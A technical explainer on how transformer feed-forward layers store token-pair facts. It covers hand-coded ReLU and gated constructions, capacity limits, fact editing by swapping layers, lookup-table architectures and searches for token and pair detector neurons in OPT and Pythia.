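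Label 0 needs both neurons because of the crossed pattern among "Michael", "Tim", "Jordan" and "Duncan". A neuron that is silent on "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" can fire on "Michael Duncan" or on "Tim Jordan", but not on both. Neuron 1 fires on the first of these and neuron 2 on the second. The complete input weights are:

| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
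| Michael (first) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Tim (first) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Larry (first) | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jordan (second) | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Duncan (second) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Bird (second) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Adding the two rows for each name and applying ReLU gives the following results.

| Name | Right label | Active neuron | Logit of label 0 | Logit of label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
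| Michael Jordan | 0 | 3 | 0 | −4 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Michael Bird | 1 | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 1 | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Tim Bird | 1 | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Larry Jordan | 0 | 3 | 0 | −4 |
| Larry Duncan | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Larry Bird | 1 | none | 0 | 0 |

The layer labels eight of the nine names correctly. All four neurons output zero for "Larry Bird", so the two labels tie. Raising the weight of "Bird" on neuron 1 from 1 to 2 would fix this by giving neuron 1 an activation of −1 + 2 = 1 for "Larry Bird" and lowering label 0's score to −2. The other two names with "Bird" would keep their labels. Linsefors's method doesn't allow this change because it restricts weights to −1, 0 and 1, whereas a trained network can use any value.

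The layer works like a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored item but sometimes reports one that was never stored. The layer always gives the right label the top score, so it errs only when a wrong label ties for that score.

Using more neurons per label (a larger S) makes ties less likely, because more neurons would have to be silent by accident at once. But each neuron is then assigned to more labels and has to be silent on more facts. With 100 labels and 100 neurons, each neuron has to be silent on 10% of all facts if S = 10, and on 30% if S = 30. Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore tried a range of S values for every network, and the best S rose with the number of neurons.

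Replacing the zeros with positive output weights did not change the predicted labels. A neuron with output weights of −2 for its own labels and 1 for all others behaves like one with −3 and 0, plus an extra 1 for every label. The extra 1 raises all logits equally, so it cannot change which is highest.

### How the hand-built layer compares with a trained one

Linsefors and Bushnaq compared the method with fully trained networks of the same architecture. They also tested a hybrid that keeps the hand-coded input weights and trains only the output weights.

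| Network | Facts stored at 90% accuracy | Exponent at 90% | Facts stored at 100% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Baseline | 1.97 | Baseline |
| Hybrid | 3.5 times fewer | 2.04 | 3.5 times fewer |
| Hand-coded | 9.7 times fewer | 1.93 | About 27 times fewer at one size, and getting worse with size |

The exponent describes how the number of facts grows with the width of the network when the vocabulary and the number of neurons grow in proportion. With an exponent of 2, doubling the width quadruples both the number of facts and the number of parameters, so the number of facts per parameter stays about the same. By this measure, the hand-coded layer at 90% accuracy scales about as well as the trained one. Over a tenfold increase in width, the difference between 1.93 and 1.97 would reduce the number of facts it stores, relative to the trained layer, by only another 10% or so,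 and Linsefors and Bushnaq caution against reading much into small differences between exponents.

At 100% accuracy the method does not keep pace, and they suspect a flaw in it. Part of the problem may be that a larger table has more chances for a tie. If each fact has a 0.1% chance of a tie, and ties are independent, a table of 1,000 facts has a 37% chance of having none, and a table of 10,000 facts has about a 0.005% chance. Such rare ties would hardly affect results under the 90% criterion. To store a larger table perfectly, a method has to make ties less likely for each fact, or repair the last few by hand as with "Larry Bird".

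The hybrid's results suggest that the output weights account for much of the gap. Training them alone raises the number of facts stored at 90% accuracy by a factor of about 2.8. This is much simpler than training the whole network, because the activations are fixed and only a linear classifier has to be found. The remaining factor of 3.5 comes from the input weights. Still, the hand-coded input weights are much better than random ones, since a network with random input weights and trained output weights stored far fewer facts than the hybrid. The random version improved somewhat faster with size, so its disadvantage may shrink in larger networks.

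The trained weights also differ from the hand-coded ones. Networks trained on as many facts as the hand-coded layer can hold have input weights in three clusters, a narrow one at zero and a broader one on either side, somewhat like the hand-coded values of −1, 0 and 1. In networks trained on as many facts as they can learn, the input weights are much more spread out. The hand-coded output weights have only two values, zero and a negative number, while the trained output weights form large positive and negative clusters and a small one at zero.

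A more basic difference in the activations is that the hand-coded layer marks a label with inactive neurons, while the trained networks seem to mark it with active ones. The trained networks' activations also vary more gradually. Linsefors and Bushnaq made these comparisons by looking at plots, so the comparisons don't explain how the trained networks work. But they make it unlikely that the trained networks use Linsefors's method with better-chosen numbers.

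In a different toy task, a small ReLU network did learn something close to a Bloom filter, using active neurons. The network had to spread probability evenly over a given set of tokens. Its input weights formed two clusters, which gave each token a random-looking code of neurons. A token outside the set usually received a large share of the probability only when the tokens in the set together activated every neuron in that token's code. The task involves recognising single tokens, not combining two, so the result shows only that training can find such codes.

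### Other ways to write facts without training

A hand construction can come much closer to a trained network on some tasks. In *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, Boris the Brave (2025) trained a simple model on a random table of bits. The model learned about 2 bits per parameter over a reasonable range of sizes, compared with 1.58 for his best construction. A weight that can take only three values holds at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so a construction limited to −1, 0 and 1 could not store more. The trained solution was spread across all the neurons, and he could not fully explain it.

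Gated layers allow a much simpler construction. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) store facts that map one vector, the key, to another, the value. They choose both sets of input weights at random. For each fact, they multiply the value by the list of neuron activations that its key produces, and they average these products over all facts to get the output matrix. The full paper, *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), specifies that the construction leaves out the activation function, so each neuron multiplies its two readings of the input. The resulting layers need 6 to 10 times as many parameters as trained ones to store the same number of facts.

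When this layer receives a key, it outputs a mixture of all the stored values, and each value's share depends on how similar its key is to the one received. With random input weights, the similarity of two keys of length 1 is on average proportional to the square of their dot product. Unrelated keys have dot products near zero, so squaring makes their shares very small.

Keys made from token pairs are harder to keep apart. Suppose each key is the sum of two token vectors at right angles, rescaled to length 1. Two pairs that share a token then have a dot product of 1/2, and the wrong pair's value contributes a quarter as much as the right one's. If every token occurs in 10 facts at its position, each fact shares a token with 18 others. Together, those 18 contribute 4.5 times as much as the right answer, although their contribution is spread over many labels. Garcia and colleagues also have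 a version that solves for the output weights by least squares, which can compensate for these overlaps. Inside a transformer block, that version stays within a factor of 3 of trained layers, but they did not test it on random token pairs.

Shortly before publishing, Linsefors and Bushnaq came across *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), which describes a gated construction. In preliminary tests, it did better than their hybrid but still much worse than a trained layer. They kept their own method because they doubt that gradient descent would learn anything like the gated construction. They eventually want to find facts in the weights of trained models, and a layer that stores facts in a way trained models don't would help little with that, even if it stored many.

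In August 2026, one of the two reported in a comment that AI agents had been working on the challenge for a few days, in a project with the researcher Dan Braun. As the author remembered it, the agents had found hand-coded solutions that stored about as many facts as trained networks, and sometimes slightly more. If this is correct, the factor of 9.7 is out of date. The author wanted to verify the solutions before publishing them, and meanwhile had the agents looking for solutions whose weights and activations also resemble those of a trained network.

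## How many pair facts fit, and when an explicit table is better

Trained networks store more pair facts than hand-coded ReLU tables of the same size, but their capacity is also limited. Part of this limit follows from counting alone, so it holds however the layer works.

### The counting limit

There are V^F ways to fill in a table of F token pairs if each pair can have any of V labels. A layer with W weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) different settings, and each setting produces only one table. A layer that can store any such table therefore needs 2^(bW) to be at least V^F, which means

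bW ≥ F log₂ V

Each fact takes log₂ V bits to store, where V is the number of possible labels. That is 1 bit for two labels and 15.6 bits if the label can be any of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

The first feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small (2019) has 3,072 neurons, and the residual stream has 768 entries, so the layer's two matrices contain 2 × 768 × 3,072, or about 4.7 million, weights. If each weight holds 2 bits, the layer holds 9.4 million bits, enough for about 600,000 pair facts. The vocabulary allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, so the layer has room for about one pair in 4,200. All twelve feed-forward layers together would have room for about one in 350.

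This calculation treats every label as equally likely. Real text is more predictable, and if the label of a typical pair had only 8 bits of uncertainty, about 1.2 million facts would fit.

The limit also assumes the layer can output anything for pairs outside the table. If the layer has to output nothing for those pairs, its weights must also record which pairs are in the table. Choosing F pairs out of N takes about F log₂(eN/F) bits, where e is 2.718. For GPT-2's layer, this adds about 14 bits per fact and reduces the number of facts that fit to around 310,000. A language model can tolerate false alarms on pairs that never occur in text, so it probably doesn't need all of these extra bits.

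### How many bits a weight holds

The figure of 2 bits per weight matches what Boris the Brave measured in his toy model of random tables. Each of two input tokens could take m values, and the network had to learn a random bit for each of the m² combinations. With fixed random embeddings and about as many neurons as embedding entries, training reached zero loss once the network had roughly m²/2 parameters, which is about 2 bits per parameter.

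He pictures each neuron as a grid, with a row for each first token and a column for each second token. His example is this table of nine bits:

| | Second token 1 | Second token 2 | Second token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First token 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First token 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two AND neurons with a bias of −1 can produce it. One has weights of 1 on values 1 and 3 of both tokens, so it fires on the four corners. The other has weights of 1 on values 1 and 2 of the first token and on value 2 of the second, so it fires on the top two cells of the middle column. Adding the two grids gives the table. A neuron has only about 2m input weights to shape m² cells, so a large random table needs many overlapping grids. The trained networks also used fractional weights and subtracted some grids from others.

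Measurements on language models give a similar figure. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws*, found that language models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, counting all parameters, not only those in feed-forward layers. According to *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, several studies have found that the number of facts a trained model stores grows with its size at the rate the counting limit allows.

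A layer that is trained separately and then inserted into a transformer may hold fewer pair facts. In one *MLPs are Hebbians* experiment, a gated layer with 393,216 weights stored 16,384 facts, each with one of 16,384 possible labels. At 14 bits per fact, the layer stored 0.58 bits per weight, although a smaller layer might have been enough. At the same rate, GPT-2's first layer would hold about 176,000 pair facts instead of 600,000.

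### Signal and cross-talk

Garcia and colleagues' gated layer, described in the previous section, stores facts as a sum of key-value products, one for each fact. Its output is a mixture of all the stored labels:

output = Σₜ vₜ K(kₜ, x)

Here vₜ is the label vector of fact t, kₜ is its key vector and x is the input. The similarity K is the dot product of the neuron activations that the key and the input produce.

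Facts interfere because keys and labels overlap. For fact i and a wrong label with vector u, the margin is

(vᵢ − u) · vᵢ K(kᵢ, kᵢ) + Σₜ≠ᵢ (vᵢ − u) · vₜ K(kₜ, kᵢ)

The part before the sum is the signal, which comes from the fact itself. The sum is cross-talk from all the other facts.

Suppose the layer stores "Michael Jordan" with "basketball" and "Michael Phelps" with "swimming". The names share a token, so K between them is 1/4 on average, compared with 1 between a name and itself. Let the two label vectors have length 1 and be at right angles. For "Michael Jordan", "basketball" scores 1 and "swimming" scores 0.25, so the signal is 1, the cross-talk is −0.25 and the margin is 0.75. Four swimmers called Michael in total would reduce the margin to zero, while another basketball player called Michael would add 0.25 to it.

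For keys and labels that point in random directions, *MLPs are Hebbians* gives a bound on the smallest margin over all facts and all wrong labels:

smallest margin ≥ 1 − C √(F log F / (m d))

F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons, d the number of entries in the residual stream and C a constant. The 1 is the signal and the rest is cross-talk.

The square root comes from adding random errors. Two unrelated keys typically have a similarity of about 1/√m, and two unrelated labels have a dot product of about 1/√d, both with random signs. Each of the other facts therefore contributes an error of about 1/√(md). Because the signs are random, F such errors add up to about √F times the size of one. The factor √(log F) accounts for the largest total error across all combinations of fact and wrong label.

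The bound stays positive as long as md grows in proportion to F log F. A gated layer has 3md weights, so the number of weights per fact grows with log F, as the counting limit requires when there are as many labels as facts.

Guaranteeing a larger margin takes more weights per fact. With C set to 1 for illustration and natural logarithms, the bound for a gated layer with GPT-2's dimensions is positive up to about 194,000 facts. For a margin of 0.5, the limit drops to 54,000 facts. For a fixed number of facts, raising the guaranteed margin from 0 to 0.5 takes four times as many weights.

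Real keys and labels tend to cluster. The general version of the bound includes penalties for similar keys, similar labels, and cases where facts with similar keys also have easily confused labels. The number of weights needed grows with the square of these penalties.

Token pairs can have crowded keys because common words occur in many pairs. The key penalty depends on the sum of squared similarities between one key and all the others. With 54,000 facts, 3,072 neurons and random keys, this sum is about 18. If one token occurs in 5,000 of the facts, the keys for those facts have a similarity of about 1/4 to one another, which adds about 312 to the sum for each of them. With everything else equal, the bound then requires about 19 times as many weights. A few very common tokens could therefore use up much of the layer's capacity.

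The bound tracked the measured margins closely in the researchers' tests, including one with vectors from a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The "facts" in that test were up to 128 of the layer's recorded inputs, each paired with its output. The formula therefore seems to hold when vectors are clustered realistically, but the test does not show that Qwen stores its own facts this way.

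*MLPs are Hebbians* shows that any feed-forward layer exactly equals a sum of key-value products, after a correction for how its neurons' activations vary together. But the keys can be almost any large enough set of inputs, and the values are the layer's own outputs on them, so the result cannot show which facts a trained layer stores.

### Constructions that approach the limit

In 2024, Nichani, Lee and Bietti published the first construction with a guarantee close to the counting limit. According to *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, their proof requires on the order of F (log V)¹² weights and assumes that keys and labels point in random directions. The limit is F log V, so the proof exceeds it by a factor of (log V)¹¹, or about 240 billion for GPT-2's vocabulary. Such proofs are loose, and the measured gap was far smaller.

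The December 2025 construction has an encoder that produces a short code for each fact and a decoder that turns the code into a label. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, in *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, explain the encoder with token pairs. Each token has its own entry in the input, and the pair "A B" puts 1 in A's entry and −1 in B's. There is one gated neuron per token:

1. The gate of A's neuron reads A's entry through a ReLU. It is 1 when A comes first and 0 when A comes second or is missing.
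2. The linear weight of A's neuron on B's entry is −h, where h is the number that the layer should output for "A B". The −1 in B's entry turns this into +h.
3. The neuron multiplies the two readings and outputs h. All other gates are closed, so h is also the sum over all neurons.

If h is 5 for "A B" and 2 for "B A", the layer outputs those values. This works much like Bushnaq's selector neurons, except that a closed gate replaces the large negative weight. It uses about two weights per pair.

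With ordinary embeddings, which don't have a separate entry for each token, the designer picks the gate weights at random and solves linear equations for the linear weights. If the activation function is one such as SiLU or GELU, these equations have a solution for almost any set of keys when the number of neurons times the number of stream entries is at least the number of keys.

The encoder outputs one number per fact, but a label vector has hundreds of entries. Using a separate encoder for each entry would take on the order of d weights per fact. Dugan and colleagues avoid this by giving each label a short random code, which a random matrix expands to full size. The expanded vector can be approximate, as long as it gives the right label the highest score. The code length can therefore grow with log V, which reduces the total number of weights to the order of F log V.

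The codes have to be longer if the label vectors are hard to separate. The best output for a label may not be its own vector. Suppose label 1 has the vector (1, 0) and label 2 has (2, 0). Outputting label 1's own vector gives scores of 1 and 2, so label 2 scores higher. Outputting (−1, 0) gives −1 and −2, so label 1 scores higher. The December paper measures how well the best possible outputs separate a set of label vectors. This measure predicted the layer size needed with an R² above 0.97 for both constructed and trained layers.

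In tests, the encoder-decoder layers needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than Nichani and colleagues' construction. Trained layers were still about 20 times smaller than the encoder-decoder layers. Training the encoder and decoder separately narrowed this gap to a factor of about 4, so the split seems to account for only part of the disadvantage.

*MLPs are Hebbians* followed in July 2026. The best version of its construction chooses all three weight matrices by least squares and needs 10 to 104 times fewer weights than the 2024 construction. Like the December construction, it uses gated layers rather than the plain ReLU layers of the hand-coding challenge. The December paper also extends its construction to layers without gates, with a small error allowed.

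Both papers call their constructions optimal in the number of weights. But with random embeddings, each weight needs more bits of precision as the table grows, so the total number of bits exceeds the counting limit by a logarithmic factor.

### Why a stored fact may be unusable

A layer stores a fact if the right label gets the highest score when the input is exactly the fact's key. Inside a transformer, the input comes from attention and rarely matches the key exactly. Suppose the right label leads by 0.5, and each unit of error in the input can reduce the lead by up to 2. The right label then still scores highest for any error smaller than 0.25. If the lead were only 0.01, the error would have to be smaller than 0.005 to guarantee this.

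*MLPs are Hebbians* tests this with sequences that contain one key token among irrelevant ones. Attention has to find the key and pass it to a feed-forward layer that stores the answer. The researchers trained layers of 16 to 256 neurons to store 2,048 facts, and inserted them into a transformer whose attention had already learned to find keys. On its own, a layer could recall every fact as soon as its smallest margin was positive, but the whole transformer was less accurate until the margin was well above zero. Attention's errors also grew with the number of irrelevant tokens.

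*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* describes whitening, which stretches clustered label vectors apart before storage and undoes the stretch in the output weights. Stronger whitening let a layer store more facts, but it also made the output more sensitive to small changes in the input, and the transformer could retrieve a smaller share of the stored facts.

The training objective matters too. In a later experiment, a layer trained only to rank the right label first got every fact right on its own, but accuracy was about 90% when the layer was used inside a transformer. Training the layer to reproduce the whole label vector instead raised the transformer's accuracy to 99.8%.

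A transformer's accuracy doesn't show whether it uses its feed-forward layer, because attention weights can memorise facts too. Both papers therefore replace the layer with one that stores a different table and check whether the transformer gives the new answers without further training. Under this test, the July 2026 construction needed 15 to 63 times fewer weights than the 2024 one. When the researchers measured only accuracy on the original table, transformers with the trained or newly constructed layers seemed to store two to eight times as many facts as in the replacement test, so attention was probably storing some of them.

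The transformers, which all had a single layer, needed unusual designs to pass the stricter test. For example, the researchers removed the residual connection after attention and fixed the head's value and output matrices so that the head copied vectors unchanged. Ordinary models keep that connection and learn those matrices during training.

### Editing facts by swapping the layer

If a transformer looks up its facts in one replaceable layer, you can edit those facts by building a new layer. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* introduced this method. Replacing the whole table gave more than 99% accuracy on the new facts and increased prediction loss on other tokens by about 3%.

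*MLPs are Hebbians* has the more detailed comparison. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on sentences that say who wrote each of 16,384 books, with each title and each author as a single token. A gated layer of 512 neurons stored the facts, and a small trainable component beside it handled the wording of the sentences. They then gave 10% of the books new authors and compared the layer swap with three methods that adjust existing weights. ROME changes one fact at a time, MEMIT changes many together, and AlphaEdit tries to restrict its changes to directions that unedited facts do not use.

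| Method | Edited facts correct | Unedited facts correct | Overall score | Perplexity on other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer swap | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.999 | × 1.02 |
| AlphaEdit | 48.2% | 76.6% | 0.550 | × 1.01 |
| MEMIT | 0.4% | 99.5% | 0.005 | × 1.00 |
| ROME | 83.4% | 0.1% | 0.003 | × 2.41 |

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies and a third, which measures accuracy on edited facts when they are reworded. ROME made most of its edits but erased nearly everything else, while MEMIT preserved the old facts but made almost no edits. With only 2% of the facts edited, AlphaEdit scored 0.924 and MEMIT scored 0.729.

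The comparison favours swapping because building the new layer requires the complete list of facts, whereas the other methods are meant for models whose stored facts nobody has listed. The scores also depend on how the facts are stored. When the original layer was constructed with 1,024 neurons rather than trained, the best of the three methods scored 0.847 at 10%, and swapping scored above 0.98.

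### Looking up single tokens

A layer that stores facts in shared weights must tolerate cross-talk and noisy inputs. A lookup table avoids both by giving each entry its own row and finding the row from the token's number in the vocabulary.

*MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) turns every feed-forward layer of a transformer into such a table. During training, each feed-forward layer reads the original embedding of the current token instead of the residual stream. Its output for a given token is then always the same, so one can calculate the outputs for the whole vocabulary once and store them. Only attention can combine tokens in this design, so no feed-forward neuron can detect a pair.

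The design therefore roughly indicates how much ordinary feed-forward layers gain from context. Jaiswal and colleagues trained each of the following models on 50 billion tokens. Active parameters exclude the lookup tables, which can stay in slower storage.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 737 million | 737 million | 19.7 |
| MemoryLLM | 1,208 million | 402 million | 20.9 |
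| MemoryLLM | 737 million | 245 million | 22.1 |
| Ordinary | 265 million | 265 million | 23.2 |

In a model with 737 million total parameters, hiding the context from the feed-forward layers raised perplexity from 19.7 to 22.1, an increase of about 0.11 nats in prediction loss. Shrinking the ordinary model to 265 million parameters raised the loss by 0.16 nats. Feed-forward layers seem to be quite useful even when they see only the current token, but context helps substantially. Pair detection is only one use of that context, so the 0.11 nats do not measure the value of pair detection.

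A variant called Flex-MemoryLLM recovered much of the loss by giving three eighths of the feed-forward parameters back to a part that reads the residual stream. With about 1.2 billion total parameters, it came close to the performance of an ordinary model of the same size while keeping only 704 million active.

The tables mattered most in the first few layers. Removing a later table did much less damage, whereas in an ordinary model the last layers also mattered. In the first layer, similar tokens activated similar sets of neurons, with clusters for punctuation, personal names and places. These results fit the idea that early feed-forward layers in ordinary models partly serve to add information about single tokens, before or alongside any pair detection. The evidence is indirect because a model trained without context in these layers may divide the work differently.

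Jaiswal and colleagues also reduced the tables' contribution to see which tasks depended on it. At half strength, accuracy fell by 70% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and by 39% on a set of easy science questions. It fell by only 4% on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. They conclude that the tables matter more for recall than for reasoning. But the model's accuracy on Winogrande was only 52% to begin with, and guessing gives 50%, so it could not have fallen much.

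### Keeping token identity available at every layer

A lookup table can also supplement ordinary feed-forward layers. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) add tables in *TIDE* because they think standard transformers, which look up each token's embedding only once, lose information about which token they are processing.

Another problem with rare tokens is that their embeddings get little training. In one example run of 200 billion tokens, the rarest tokens receive about 1,700 updates, while the most common receive over a billion. Tokens that occur in similar contexts can also end up with almost the same vector. In a one-billion-parameter model, the vectors for pairs such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen" stayed very close through most of the layers.

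A feed-forward layer has difficulty giving different outputs to tokens whose inputs are nearly the same. If two inputs differ by 0.1, and the layer can magnify differences at most fivefold, its outputs differ by at most 0.5. If the correct outputs differ by 1, at least one output is off by 0.25 or more. A steeper layer could separate the two inputs, but it would also magnify noise, and this trade-off also limits usable fact storage. The problem affects a neuron for "Michael Jordan" whenever the residual stream barely distinguishes "Michael" from "Michel".

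TIDE has several tables, each with one vector per token. At every layer, a small router uses the residual stream after attention to set how much of the current token's vector from each table to add, and it can add nothing. These proportions depend on context, so TIDE can respond to pairs in a limited way. If the previous token shifts weight from one table to another, the model adds a different vector for the same current token. With eight tables, though, it can only mix the same eight vectors for that token in every context.

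A billion-parameter model predicted text better with eight tables than without them, in each of ten groups of tokens sorted by frequency. Both versions trained on 200 billion tokens, but the one with tables was larger. The storage that Jaiswal and colleagues report implies about 263 million entries per table, or about 2.1 billion in total. The comparison suggests that extra storage that takes little compute to use improved the model, but it doesn't show that tables use parameters more efficiently.

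### Looking up pairs

DeepSeek's Engram, from January 2026, looks up sequences of tokens instead of single tokens. A model with such a table could recognise a familiar phrase without a pair detector.

A complete table of GPT-2's 2.5 billion ordered token pairs, with a 768-entry vector for each, would hold 1.9 trillion numbers. A practical table has to leave out most pairs or let pairs share rows. One way to share rows is to assign each pair to a row with a fixed formula, called a hash. If a million pairs use a table with ten million rows, each pair has about a 10% chance of sharing its row with another. With two such tables and independent hashes, a pair has about a 1% chance of sharing its row in both.

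A table uses far more storage per pair than a feed-forward layer. At 2 bits per weight, GPT-2's first layer needs about 8 weights for each pair fact, while a table row takes 768 numbers. The row can hold a richer output than a single label, but the table's main advantage is that it needs less computation. The feed-forward layer uses all 4.7 million of its weights for every token, whereas the table fetches only one row. If no other pair uses that row, it is also free of cross-talk, and one can edit it without affecting other facts.

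Tables handle rare pairs poorly because each row is trained only on its own pair. If two tokens each make up one in 10,000 tokens of text and occur independently, their pair appears about 2,000 times in 200 billion tokens, about as often as the rarest single tokens in TIDE's example. Many real pairs are much rarer. A feed-forward layer can apply what it learned from "Michael Jordan" to "Mike Jordan" because the inputs are similar. An explicit table is therefore most attractive for common, fixed phrases such as "hot dog", whose meaning has little to do with that of similar phrases.

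## Finding neurons that fire on tokens and pairs in a trained model

In a trained model, unlike a layer built by hand, researchers have to use each neuron's behaviour to work out what it detects. The most direct method is to run the model on a large amount of text, note where each neuron fires and see which tokens account for the firing.

### The search

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, carried out such a search on OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT models use ReLU, so a neuron's activation is either exactly zero or positive, and nobody has to decide how much activation counts as firing. The search looks for the n-grams, or sequences of n tokens, that trigger a neuron:

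1. Run the model on varied text and record every position where the neuron fires.
2. At each of these positions, note the n-gram that ends there. For n = 1 this is the current token, and for n = 2 it is the current token and the one before it. Count how many different n-grams it takes to account for 95% of the neuron's activations.
3. Keep the neuron if a short list is enough. For single tokens, the limit is five.
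4. For each n-gram on the list, check how often the neuron fires when the n-gram occurs. Drop the n-gram if the neuron fires less than 95% of the time.
5. Check that the remaining n-grams still account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations. If they do, the neuron is a detector for them.
6. Multiply the neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes and suppresses.

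Step 4 sets a minimum for recall, and step 5 sets a minimum for precision. Suppose "weather" occurs 1,000 times in the text. A neuron that fires on 970 of these and 30 times elsewhere passes both steps with 97%. A neuron that fires on all 1,000 and on 1,000 other words passes step 4 but fails step 5, because "weather" accounts for only half of its activations. A neuron that fires only on the 300 occurrences in weather forecasts passes step 5 but fails step 4, because it misses the other 700.

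Voita and colleagues used over 5 million tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems, Hacker News, Reddit and computer code. The search requires only forward passes, and they loaded one layer at a time, so a single GPU could handle even the largest model.

### Token detectors in OPT

In the 66-billion-parameter model, Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons that detect single tokens. A single layer has more than 35,000 neurons, so token detectors are rare even in the half of the network they searched. Most of these detectors respond to several variants of one word.

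| Layer | Tokens detected | Some tokens promoted | Some tokens suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | title, titles, Title | holder, holders, sponsor | title, titles |
| 5 | weather, Weather | patterns, conditions | weather, Weather |
| 10 | school, schools, School, schooling | girl, boy, district | school, schools, School |

The promoted tokens are plausible continuations, such as "patterns" after "weather" and "district" after "school". The suppressed tokens are the ones that trigger the neuron. Over 80% of the token detectors have output weights that point away from the tokens they detect. Voita and colleagues conclude that these neurons remove information about the current token while adding information about the next one. They inferred this from the weights and did not switch the neurons off to see whether the information stayed in the residual stream.

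If the output weights had random signs, the figure would be 50% instead of 80%. But the higher figure may not be specific to token detectors, since most neurons in Oh and colleagues' GELU models also weaken the signal that activates them, though by a different measure.

Different layers of the 66-billion-parameter model detect different tokens. No layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000. A full inventory of what a model detects therefore has to include many layers.

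Other neurons never fired. Voita and colleagues checked this on a larger sample of over 20 million tokens, which also included legal texts, medical abstracts and European Parliament proceedings. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on this sample. These "dead" neurons are all in the first half of the network, and the live neurons in the same layers fire less often than those in other layers.

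Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal with simple patterns such as individual words, which are few enough that a large model can give some of them their own neurons and still have neurons left over. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that early layers lack room for pair facts, since training could have used the idle neurons to store more of them. It may not have done so because a ReLU neuron that is off for every input receives no gradient.

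Some dead neurons may also be detectors for rare patterns. A pattern that occurs once in 100 million tokens will probably be missing from a sample of 20 million. But it would occur about 1,800 times in OPT's 180 billion training tokens, which might be enough for the model to learn it.

The results also do not hold for every model or every neuron. The 350-million-parameter OPT model has no dead neurons, and its neurons do not have short lists of triggers. Voita and colleagues think this is because it normalises the stream after each attention and feed-forward layer instead of before. In other models, some neurons respond to position rather than text, so no list of n-grams can describe them. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons fire on staggered ranges of positions that together cover the whole input.

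### From single tokens to pairs and triples

There is less evidence on pairs. In an appendix, Voita and colleagues report how many different pairs it takes to account for each neuron's activations, and this number is lower in larger models. They do not apply the remaining steps to pairs, so they do not count pair detectors.

They do run the full search for sequences of three tokens, with a limit of 50 sequences per neuron instead of five. Larger models have more neurons that detect these sequences, and the number of sequences covered jumps at 30 billion parameters. As with single tokens, each layer covers mostly sequences that earlier layers don't.

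A neuron can pass this test without depending on all three tokens, or even on two. For example, the tokeniser splits "Harvard" into "Har" and "vard" when no space comes before it. Suppose "vard" occurs 200 times after "Har" and five times after something else, and a neuron fires on "vard" every time. The pair "Har vard" always triggers the neuron and accounts for 200 of its 205 activations, or 98%. The neuron therefore meets the 95% criteria for a pair detector, even though the first token has no effect on it.

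To rule this out, one has to look separately at the half-matches, which are "vard" after other tokens and "Har" before other tokens. Non-linear excess summarises this four-way comparison. If the half-matches are too rare in ordinary text, one can write sentences that contain them. The five cases in this example are the only ones that distinguish a detector for "vard" from a detector for "Har vard", but they are easy to miss in an overall percentage.

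### Pairs that share neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started from a phrase and searched for the neurons that respond to it. They studied seven models from Pythia, a family of openly available research models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their method, sparse probing, trains a linear probe to detect a feature using at most k neurons. With k = 1, this finds the single neuron that best identifies the feature.

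The researchers studied over 100 features, including 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose parts mean something different when they occur separately. For each compound, they looked for neurons that fire on the whole phrase but not when either word appears next to a different word. They tested neurons on both cases and found many that individually distinguished them almost perfectly.

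When Gurnee and colleagues ran the same neurons on a much broader range of text, each one also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter model responds to "factors" in "prime factors" and to "International Coven", the beginning of "International Covenant". These neurons would pass step 4 of Voita and colleagues' search but fail step 5. Gurnee and colleagues report that all of their compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision.

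Several such neurons together can still identify a pair. In one layer, the researchers found three neurons that respond to "social security" but mostly not to the two words when they appear apart. Some unrelated inputs activate one of these neurons more strongly than "social security" does. But few inputs activate all three, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. The researchers believe this was the first example of neurons sharing features this way in a real language model.

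The sum works because, as with the readouts for random subsets, the pair is the only thing its neurons systematically have in common. It also helps that only one pair of adjacent tokens can end at any position, so two pair features never use the same neurons at once.

The weights also give some support. A neuron that adds up evidence and ignores weak matches should have large input weights and a strongly negative bias. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the size of each neuron's input weights by its bias and found that the early layers stood out for this combination. They infer that the first quarter of the feed-forward layers shares neurons much more than the rest. This evidence is indirect, since large weights and negative biases could have other causes.

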